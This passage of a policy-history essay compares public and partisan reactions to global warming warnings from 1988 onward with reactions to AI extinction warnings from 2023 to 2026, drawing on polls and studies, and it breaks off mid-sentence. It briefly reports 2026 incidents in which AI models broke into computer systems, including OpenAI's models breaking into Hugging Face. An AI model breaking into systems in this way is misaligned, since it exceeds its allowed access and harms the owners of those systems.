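Reporters applied Hansen's 99% certainty about the warming to its cause. In the New York Times, *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells US Senate* (Shabecoff, 1988) reported that he was 99% certain the warming came from a build-up of carbon dioxide and other gases. The news agency AP reported that he saw only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame those gases, but noted that he had not blamed them for the drought. According to AIP, some other reports said he was virtually certain that the greenhouse effect had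 caused the drought. Several respected scientists publicly rebuked him, though their complaint was more justified against the headlines than against his testimony.

Public attention kept growing through the summer. Scientists at a conference in Toronto called for immediate limits on greenhouse gases, fires burned in Yellowstone National Park, and members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills. By the end of the year, global warming was familiar enough to appear in popular comic strips, including *Calvin and Hobbes*.

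The figures below come from AIP and from a 1995 study by Craig Trumbo, which Dunwoody summarises in *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*.

| Measure in the United States | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on climate per major newspaper per year | about 2 (to 1987) | about 20 (1988) | rose until 1989 or 1990, then fell until at least 1992 |
| Adults who had heard of the greenhouse effect | 38% (1981), 40% (1987) | 58% (September 1988) | 79% (1989), later 86% |
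| Respondents who ranked warming as the top environmental problem | 5 to 9% | 12% at the peak (November 1989) | 5 to 9% |

Awareness lasted, but attention and strong concern did not. In 1989, many more people were "extremely concerned" than "moderately concerned", but by 1993 the two groups were equal. Dunwoody suggests that news coverage may teach people that a problem exists without persuading them that it matters, and that politicians may be the more important audience for such coverage.

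Hansen's warning succeeded in June 1988 after failing in November 1987. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992) that the audience had changed more than the claim. Scientists had warned of warming for years without attracting much attention, but the heat and drought created what he called a "social scare". He argued that people become much more receptive to a warning when it can "piggyback" on a dramatic real event. Hansen's two hearings come close to an experiment on this point, since the witness and the committee were the same. However, his testimony also changed, because in June he told the committee for the first time that the greenhouse effect had already arrived.

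Ungar attributed the decline to "demand attenuation", in which the pressure for action weakens, and "issue redirection", in which discussion moves from the original problem to something else. Ordinary changes in the weather also contributed. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had worried that people who linked the drought to global warming would dismiss climate science in the next cold season, and early 1989 was particularly cold.

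But weather explains the rise better than the fall, because yearly newspaper coverage kept growing for a year or two after the drought ended. Allan Mazur, in *Global Environmental Change in the News* (1998), notes that American coverage of warming, the ozone layer, rainforests and species extinction was high from 1987 to 1990 and then fell. It did not recover between 1992 and 1996, even though warming intensified and the White House was more sympathetic. Editors had evidently tired of all these stories. The decline is close to Downs's fourth stage. Coverage stayed above the low level of the early 1980s, which fits the fifth.

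### The spring of 2023

Attention to AI jumped before most of the warnings appeared. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Media attention rose tenfold after the release, and journalists more often associated AI with danger and quoted political leaders about it. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

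Ryazanov and colleagues also judged from Google's search figures that public interest in AI had risen to several orders of magnitude above the previous year's level. That can only be a rough impression, because Google reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, but nobody disputes that the increase was huge.

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than the model behind the original ChatGPT. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, had signed by the time the press reported it. No leading developer announced such a pause. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

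On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the statement was so short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that a long menu of remedies "dilutes the message".

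The 2023 statement's brevity made it easy to report and sign, but it left out any evidence. Readers learned that eminent people were worried and had to look elsewhere for the reasons. Hansen, by contrast, had given the Senate a temperature record and a probability that others could check.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database on 8 June for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear increase from about 2017, but only about 200 in British newspapers. The search misses articles that use other wording, such as "wipe out humanity", but extinction was probably still a small part of newspaper coverage of AI. The idea had nevertheless become familiar enough to joke about. Nerlich describes a cartoon in which a man in a pub says AI could kill everyone within two years,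 so at least they can stop worrying about climate change.

The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life also rose, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. In April 2023, 46% told the pollster YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

### How far attention fell in 2024 and 2025

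Searches for existential risk had already fallen back by the end of 2023. The later decline is harder to measure than the rise, because most counts of news and searches cover AI in general, and interest in that kept growing. Stanford University's AI Index reported that legislators in 75 countries mentioned AI 21% more often in 2024 than in 2023.

The clearest sign of the decline is a change of subject at government summits on AI. Britain called the 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called the February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Ungar's term "issue redirection" describes this well, since governments stayed interested in AI but talked less about catastrophe and more about investment and security.

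Public attention revived at times, as Downs would have expected. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing campaigners, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. A month later, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and the public supported it. Neither the book nor the statement had an effect comparable to that of the 2023 warnings.

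Stated concern about AI hardly changed during these years, even though people were hearing less about extinction. Pew's figure was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics thought the 2023 warnings were getting too much attention. The linguist Emily Bender compared AI executives to people who shout about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, called talk of extinction a "ghost story" that had taken over the debate about regulation.

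Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in every case.

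This answers only part of the complaint, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said just after reading headlines, while Bender and Whittaker were also concerned about the limited time of reporters and legislators. Worry and attention don't always change together. AIP cites research showing that people paid less attention to climate change during the Covid-19 pandemic but were no less worried about it.

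The evidence on attention also gives the critics little support. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. This was more than twice the foundation's previous grant to the group. In the climate case, the hazards that Mazur studied all received heavy coverage in the same years, so more coverage of one did not have to mean less coverage of the others.

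### September 2026

The third jump followed the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, and the public warnings in September from people who worked at the two companies or had just left. Nobody appears to have published a count of the press coverage yet. At least three organisations released national polls on AI within about a month, which is a rough sign of the interest.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

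The question used the words "could" and "potentially" and referred to future systems without giving a date, so people could express concern without thinking the outcome likely. Someone who put the risk at one in a hundred could truthfully answer "very concerned". So could someone who had never thought about the subject before the survey call, as was probably true of many people who called carbon dioxide a serious problem in 1980. The figure shows that most Americans do not find the idea absurd, but not that they expect it to happen. It cannot be compared with YouGov's 46% to measure a trend, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race.

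Other answers in the Quinnipiac University Poll suggest the public was less preoccupied with loss of control. When asked to choose, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed from March. So although the July incidents and the September warnings had put the danger in the news, they had hardly affected people's general opinion of AI.

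The other polls found a similar wish for restraint. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's news story on the same survey is headlined *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

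None of these pollsters' questions measured how much people care about AI compared with other issues. The magazine The Argument had asked about this a few months earlier, surveying 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

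So only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. Most of the 6% who named AI presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

It is strange to think that humanity will probably die out and still care more about two other issues. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Some of the 27% may also have been expressing dislike of AI more than making a forecast. Others may believe what they said but see no way to vote on it. Fortune reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI.

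The two polls do not contradict each other. The Argument asked voters what was likely, while Quinnipiac asked adults what concerned them, so one would expect the lower figure even if both had polled the same people on the same day. The 6% also dates from before the break-ins and the September warnings, and AI may have become a more important issue for voters since then.

Global warming had the same gap between concern and importance at the height of its first jump. In May 1989, 63% of Americans told Gallup that they worried about it a great deal or a fair amount, but no more than 12% ever ranked it first even among environmental problems. Ranking among the top two of all issues is harder than ranking first among environmental ones, so AI may already have mattered more to voters in a quiet month of 2026 than warming did in 1989, although voters also have more reasons to care about AI.

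### What set off each jump

In 1988 people could feel the weather but not whether greenhouse gases had caused it, and Hansen told them that nobody could know this about a single drought. Many came to half-believe that greenhouse gases were to blame anyway, because reporters kept asking about it, so the public's alarm about a real danger rested partly on a bad reason.

ChatGPT let people see first-hand, in a few minutes, that a machine could now write an essay or a computer program. This made the experts' predictions about more capable machines easier to believe. But most people found the product useful or amusing, and it did them no obvious harm. Unlike a heat wave, which is an example of what climate scientists predict, a helpful chatbot is not an example of what Hinton fears. Ordinary use probably helped the alarm to fade by making AI seem less strange each month.

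In 2026 AI models had broken into real computer systems, but few people noticed any effect, and what the public learned came mainly from the companies and their employees. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust may have made people more willing to believe employees who criticised their own companies, but it also gave them a reason to dismiss the subject as publicity.

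2023 matches 1988 better than 2026 does on Downs's stages. In both years, a warning known mainly to specialists reached most of the public for the first time. Politicians responded quickly, and within a few years the discussion had moved to other things. Ungar had remarked in 1992 that social scares might become important for problems arising from new technologies.

The case for comparing 1988 with 2026 rather than 2023 rests on what people could claim. Hansen's main point in 1988 was that a predicted effect had begun to appear, and nobody could say that about loss of control of AI in the spring of 2023. In 2026 people could point to real incidents, although their cause was disputed, as the cause of the warming had been in 1988. The resemblance concerns the evidence more than the public's attention, however, and by 2026 most people had already heard the warning.

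A later stage of the climate case resembles 2026 more closely. Around 2019, after a stark IPCC report and a series of destructive fires and storms, concern about warming, already high, rose again. Millions of people joined school strikes. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of American adults who were "alarmed" about warming grew from 18% to 33%, according to AIP, but a large majority still ranked it far below their top worries. If AI follows the same course, the September warnings will have made more people afraid, but few of them will vote on the issue. A pollster could test this by repeating The Argument's question.

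## Support across parties and how it can split (climate from 1988, AI from 2023)

Republicans and Democrats worried about global warming almost equally when it first became front-page news in the United States. By March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 82% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans believed the effects of global warming had begun. Opinion on AI is much less divided, and majorities in both parties want more regulation. But in 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to fear AI would end humanity, and by September 2026 liberals had become clearly more worried.

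### Conservative leaders who took up the climate warning

Vice President George H. W. Bush was running for president in the summer of 1988. On 31 August, about two months after Hansen's Senate testimony, he said that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect "are forgetting about the White House effect". The Los Angeles Times article *Bush Vows 'Zero Tolerance' of Environmental Polluters* (1988) reports that he called himself an environmentalist, saw no conflict between that and conservatism, and promised a global conference on the environment within a year of taking office. He did not explain who would pay for his plans. His Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, called the speech an "election-year conversion". Even if it was, Bush must have thought the subject would win him votes.

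Four weeks later, Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister and a chemist by training, spoke to the country's national academy of science. In her *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)*, she said that people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself", much as Revelle and Suess had written in 1957. Her staff had counted on television crews to light the room, but none came, so she spoke by candlelight.

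A leader of the right could ask for binding climate rules and present them as compatible with free markets. In *Speech to United Nations General Assembly (Global Environment)*, Thatcher (1989) asked for a climate convention by 1992, followed by detailed protocols that "must be binding". Otherwise, she argued, countries that kept their promises would lose business to countries that did not. In the same speech she praised nuclear power, defended multinational companies and insisted on continued economic growth.

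The two leaders' parties later took different courses. Bush signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but E&E News' *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* describes how the Republican Party had moved from worry to "doubt and inaction" by the end of his term. Thatcher complained in her 2002 book *Statecraft* that climate change gave people an excuse for socialism on a world scale. But British Conservatives mostly kept supporting climate laws for years afterwards, so the American split was not inevitable.

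### How far apart American voters moved

*A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990 Democrats and Republicans expressed almost equal worry about global warming. Guber also combined answers about six environmental problems into a scale from 0 to 18. A liberal Democrat scored higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, income, education, race and sex by about 1 point in 1990, 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010.

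Gallup has also asked for many years whether the effects of global warming have already begun.

| Year | Democrats who say yes | Republicans who say yes | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 | Guber |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 | Guber |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Gallup |

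The figures for 2001 and 2010 are from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011). About two-thirds of the growth in the partisan gap since 1998 came from Democrats becoming more convinced. Republicans changed little until 2008, then dropped 12 points in two years and have stayed near that lower level.

Republicans' views on the cause of the warming changed more than Democrats' did. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats blamed human activity. In 2026, 28% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats did. The share of Republicans who worry "a great deal" about warming was 6% in 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

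### Why the parties split over climate

Few people study climate science for themselves, so many take their opinions from politicians and commentators they trust. The political scientist John Zaller argued that the public divides along party lines when leaders do. Members of Congress were already splitting by party on environmental votes in the 1970s, long before voters disagreed about warming, which is consistent with his argument.

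If voters take cues from leaders, the people who follow an issue most closely should be the most divided. McCright and Dunlap found this pattern for climate change when they pooled ten years of Gallup polls, from 2001 to 2010. Among people who said they understood global warming very well, 79% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans believed that its effects had begun, compared with 62% and 44% among everyone else. Confident partisans may simply claim to understand more, but the gap was also wider among college graduates (34 points) than among other people (19 points). If Republicans doubted warming only because they lacked information, educated Republicans should have been much closer to Democrats.

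Conservatives' doubts about climate change seem to come more from what politicians and commentators were saying about it than from a general distrust of science. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested this by comparing two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news more were more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news made no difference to whether they accepted evolution.

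Voters also react against the other side's leaders. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, built a measure of climate scepticism from nearly 200 polls and compared its changes with possible causes. They concluded that Democratic politicians who spoke up for climate science had provoked a backlash among Republicans. Big Think reports that the politicians' messages came before the rise in scepticism, and that an experiment with nearly 3,000 adults supported the same conclusion. The best-known advocate was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, whose film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. Guber suspects that he both drew attention to the danger and helped to politicize it.

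Organised opposition started earlier, around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, when conservative foundations and think tanks began to campaign against climate science with support from oil and coal companies. They promoted a few dissenting scientists, most of whom benefited from ties to such groups, according to McCright (2009) in *Social Bases of Climate Change*. Reporters who wanted to present both sides gave these scientists more coverage than their standing justified. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders used the dissenters' arguments.

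But in 1998, after several years of this campaign, Republican voters were still as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun. In 2002 the strategist Frank Luntz was still advising Republican candidates to assure voters that they cared about the environment. The campaign probably influenced voters slowly, by first giving politicians arguments. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often disagrees with other environmentalists, objects that the usual account of organised denial leaves out the messages Republicans heard from Democrats. The objection is fair, but the campaign and the Democrats' messages could easily reinforce each other.

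The cost of the remedy helps explain why Republicans rather than Democrats became the doubters. McCright and Dunlap argue that conservatives saw a binding treaty as a threat to economic growth, free markets and national sovereignty. UCSB Geography's *American Opinions about the Cause of Climate Change Based on Politics* cites experiments in which people rejected information about a problem when they objected to its possible solutions. The timing partly fits. When Bush made his promise in 1988, nobody had said how much action would cost. In 1997, as the Kyoto Protocol made the cost more concrete, a survey team led by Jon Krosnick found the first hint of a party divide, although the national average was stable. However, the gap grew fastest after the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, when the threat of a treaty was smaller.

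*The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011) points out that some of the gap is part of a wider polarization of American politics. Polarization cannot be the whole explanation, because global warming divided the parties more than any other problem Gallup asked about in 2010, including illegal immigration and health care. The explanation with the best evidence is that voters follow cues from their party's leaders, which both polls over time and experiments support. Objections to the cost of climate policy gave Republican leaders a reason to send those cues, and the organized campaign gave them arguments to use.

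### Agreement on AI

In 2025 President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state laws that regulate AI. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, note that 17 Republican governors had opposed it.

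Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that the measure would fail. A senator could also have voted to remove it to protect the powers of the states, without fearing AI. Near-unanimity may not last, either. In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and within a decade the parties were far apart on climate policy.

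Voters in the two parties also agreed, though to a lesser degree. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In an April 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

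Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" on AI regulation, because party made no significant difference once they had controlled for ideology and other traits. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of any party split. Before these controls, the gap between the parties was 12 points, about the same as the climate gap in 2001.

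In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked in a survey whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said yes (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). In a second survey that summer, the figures were 80% and 58% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The first survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, whom Trump beat in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than he had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 22% in each party thought she would have done about the same. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the surveys, said that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". If climate opinion is a guide, what they do could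 greatly influence opinion on AI.

Later in the year, support for safety rules was too broad for the two parties to be on opposite sides. The Quinnipiac University Poll in September found only 9% of adults against compulsory independent safety standards for AI companies. Around three in ten American adults call themselves Republicans, so even if all the opponents were Republicans, about 70% of Republicans did not oppose the standards.

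### Signs of a split over AI

In 2023, Pew found that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the two figures were nearly equal, because the Republican figure had fallen to 50% and the Democratic figure had risen to 51%. Pew also found in March 2025 that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

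Fear of extinction has changed more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. The split came from growing concern among liberals, since the conservative figure hardly changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a separate poll from that month, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

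Opinions of AI companies have also begun to divide by party. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had growing gaps in the same direction. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point, even though the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, although the newspaper writes that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

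Republicans and Democrats may also respond differently to the same messenger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August, in which liberals and conservatives used a dial to rate a message about AI risk as they heard it. The first version quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the quotations with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and both groups found the new message much more persuasive.

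Focus groups are small, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds, so they cannot be sure how much of the improvement came from the incident. But the result is plausible, because someone who distrusts Altman can dismiss his prediction more easily than a break-in his own company has admitted.

### What each poll question measures

These polls appear to disagree partly because they ask about different things.

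| Question | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, 2023 (Anderson and Bishop) | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Same | Pew, June 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Same | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
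| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov, 2023 | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| Same | YouGov, September 2026 | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| Risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Democrats and Republicans can be equally concerned about AI in daily life for different reasons, because a question that broad lets people think of whatever bothers them most. When YouGov asked about technology in general in early 2026, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about its effect on the environment, while 63% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans were concerned about its effect on moral values. Equal concern about AI in daily life therefore does not show that the parties would support the same laws.

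Answers to the regulation question also reflect people's opinion of whoever is in office. In 2026, Republicans who say that the government has done too little are criticising Trump, a president of their own party. Party loyalty probably accounts for some of the gap between Republicans and Democrats, and it makes the 58% of Republicans who want more regulation more impressive.

Questions about extinction come closest to measuring how people receive the warning about loss of control, but their results can't always be compared. In the survey on technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Some of them could have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so the 9-point gap cannot serve as a midpoint between YouGov's AI figures for 2023 and September 2026. YouGov's figures also compare liberals with conservatives, who usually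 differ more than Democrats and Republicans do.

The gap between the parties can depend on which aspect of an issue a poll asks about. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, reported by UPI (2026), most Democrats worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, but no more than 38% of Republicans did. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked that summer about building data centers in people's own area, 54% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were opposed, up from 39% and 57% a few months earlier. Republicans seem to oppose the buildings without accepting the environmental argument against them.

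Engagious found something similar on safety rules. Participants supported all six policies it tested, such as mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the general idea of "more regulation" but would accept specific rules. In the climate experiments, people who disliked the remedy doubted the problem. With AI, many conservatives have so far accepted remedies without being convinced of the worst danger, so they have less reason to deny that danger.

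### How far the trend can be read

On the extinction question, the change since 2023 resembles the first decade of the climate split. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who said that warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 6. The share of liberals who fear extinction from AI rose by 19 points in about three years, while the share of conservatives fell by 1. Republicans' belief that warming had begun fell steeply only after 2008, and conservatives' fear of extinction from AI has not yet fallen steeply.

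However, the comparison rests on two dates, and other questions gave mixed results. Democrats became more concerned relative to Republicans on Pew's question about daily life, but the party gap on Annenberg's regulation question narrowed slightly, by less than the surveys could reliably detect. The polls support the view that a gap in fear has opened, but they do not show that it will keep growing or that it has extended to views on regulation.

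The change may also have more to do with who is president than with AI. Republicans were the more concerned party under Joe Biden, and Democrats caught up or overtook them under Trump. Voters who distrust the government may worry more about any new technology it is supposed to control. This can't fully explain the climate gap, which widened under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. If the party in power explains the change on AI, Republicans' concern should rise again under a Democratic president.

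For now, researchers and company executives issue most of the warnings about losing control of AI, and neither party is identified with them. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that this could change quickly if Republicans began to hear about the danger mainly from Democratic politicians.

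## Calls for more research as a reason to wait (climate 1989 to 2002, AI 2023 to 2026)

Politicians can ask for more research when they want neither to deny a warning nor to act on it. The request is often sincere, as it was in *Changing Climate*, an American panel's 1983 report. But governments can also use it to postpone a decision indefinitely, and companies can spend money to keep a question looking unsettled. Sincere and insincere requests sound much the same, so it helps to look at what the person asking is prepared to do.

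### Research as policy under the first President Bush

George H. W. Bush's advisers disagreed about how much evidence a climate treaty needed. His secretary of state, James Baker, told an international working group in 1989 that "we cannot wait until all the uncertainties have been resolved", according to a State Department memo quoted by The Durango Herald. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reports that in the autumn, science adviser Allan Bromley and chief of staff John Sununu argued that the evidence was too thin to begin writing a treaty that could cost American industry billions of dollars. William Reilly, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, replied that the United States risked looking like a laggard. Bush eventually agreed to host the first treaty talks.

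In April 1990 George H. W. Bush invited 17 countries to a White House conference on the science and economics of warming. In his *Remarks at the Opening Session of the White House Conference* (1990), he described two scientists who had contradicted each other on a television talk show that Sunday. He asked where this left everyone and said, "What we need are facts." He had asked Congress to raise the research budget by 60%, to more than $1 billion for 1991. The two scientists were a poor sample of expert opinion, and the IPCC was about to publish a much better guide to it.

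The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Urges More Study of Climate Change Data* (1990) reported that several European delegations were unhappy because the agenda left no time to discuss what governments should do. The Dutch already planned to stop their carbon dioxide emissions from growing by 1995. Klaus Töpfer, the West German environment minister, said in a statement that gaps in knowledge "must not be used as an excuse for worldwide inaction" (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

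American officials gave two reasons for waiting. The energy secretary, James Watkins, thought it might take five years to gather enough data for a national commitment. Michael Boskin, the president's chief economist, said that goals like the Dutch one would cost the United States at least 1% of its national product, or about $50 billion a year. Mary Beth Zimmerman of the Alliance to Save Energy objected that the economists' models left out benefits such as better health. Boskin's argument was still serious, because it is more important to check that a remedy is needed when it is expensive.

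Bush responded to the accusation of stalling in his *Remarks at the Closing Session of the White House Conference* (1990). He said that "we've never considered research a substitute for action" and listed policies that would cut greenhouse gases by 15% in ten years. His government had adopted these policies for various environmental reasons, and they included phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals, which the Montreal Protocol already restricted. He said he would support a climate convention "if a decision is made" that emissions had to fall, but not who would make that decision or what evidence they would need.

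In a 1990 memo on how to present the IPCC's first report, Decker, the acting head of the Department of Energy's research office, recommended that the department promote the full scientific report and play down the two summaries, which he thought made "too strong a case for global warming". This advice was hard to object to, even though few politicians would read the full report.

In November 1990 President Bush signed the *Global Change Research Act*. It required a ten-year research plan within a year, a revised plan at least every three years and an annual account of spending. At least every four years, officials had to send the president and Congress an assessment of the findings, the remaining uncertainties and the likely trends over the next 25 to 100 years. Congress foresaw that someone might use the programme as an excuse for delay, and wrote that nothing in that part of the law should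 "preclude or delay" federal action on climate change. But it also wrote that effective policies "will rely on greatly improved scientific understanding", and it named no finding that would oblige anyone to act.

The research money was real, but less of it was new than it appeared. The Scientist's *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research* reports that the 1990 budget of $664 million was five times the previous year's, mainly because NASA had moved almost $500 million of its spending into the programme. By November 1993 the total had reached $3.7 billion, according to *Global Change Research and NASA's Earth Observing System* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The office thought the programme would help answer some of the most important scientific questions, but found that cheaper measurements from the ground, aircraft and balloons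 were underfunded. It also found that the main satellite system would last only 15 years, although separating human influence from natural variation takes decades of observations.

### The oil industry's campaign for doubt

Bush wanted research partly because he was unsure, but several industry groups wanted to keep the public unsure. The Global Climate Coalition, the lobby group that accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" in 1996, had started work in 1989. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) describes how the coalition monitored and contested climate science, commissioned economic studies to support its case and tried to change how the public understood the issue. In its first year, it paid for a study of the cost of cutting carbon emissions by 20% within a decade.

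According to Grist, the coalition spent between $500,000 and $2 million a year, at most about a five-hundredth of what the government wanted to spend on research in 1991. Although its publicity suggested otherwise, its technical advisers told members in a 1995 draft primer that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and that nobody could deny it. The coalition disbanded in 2002, the year after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

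Individual companies made similar plans. Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee quotes an Exxon strategy from 1988 and 1989 to "extend the science" and "emphasize the uncertainty". These aims support each other, since a company that funds research can truthfully say that scientists are still working on the question. In 1991 coal and electricity companies set out to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

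The fullest surviving plan, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker 1998), dates from April 1998, four months after governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol. Staff from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern Company and several think tanks drew it up in a workshop, and Walker sent them the draft from the American Petroleum Institute. The group thought industry had been wrong to argue only about cost, because this made the United States look selfish. It had a survey in which 58% of 1,100 "informed Americans" said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term, human-caused change.

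The group wrote that it would achieve victory when average citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and when this became part of the "conventional wisdom". It proposed to:

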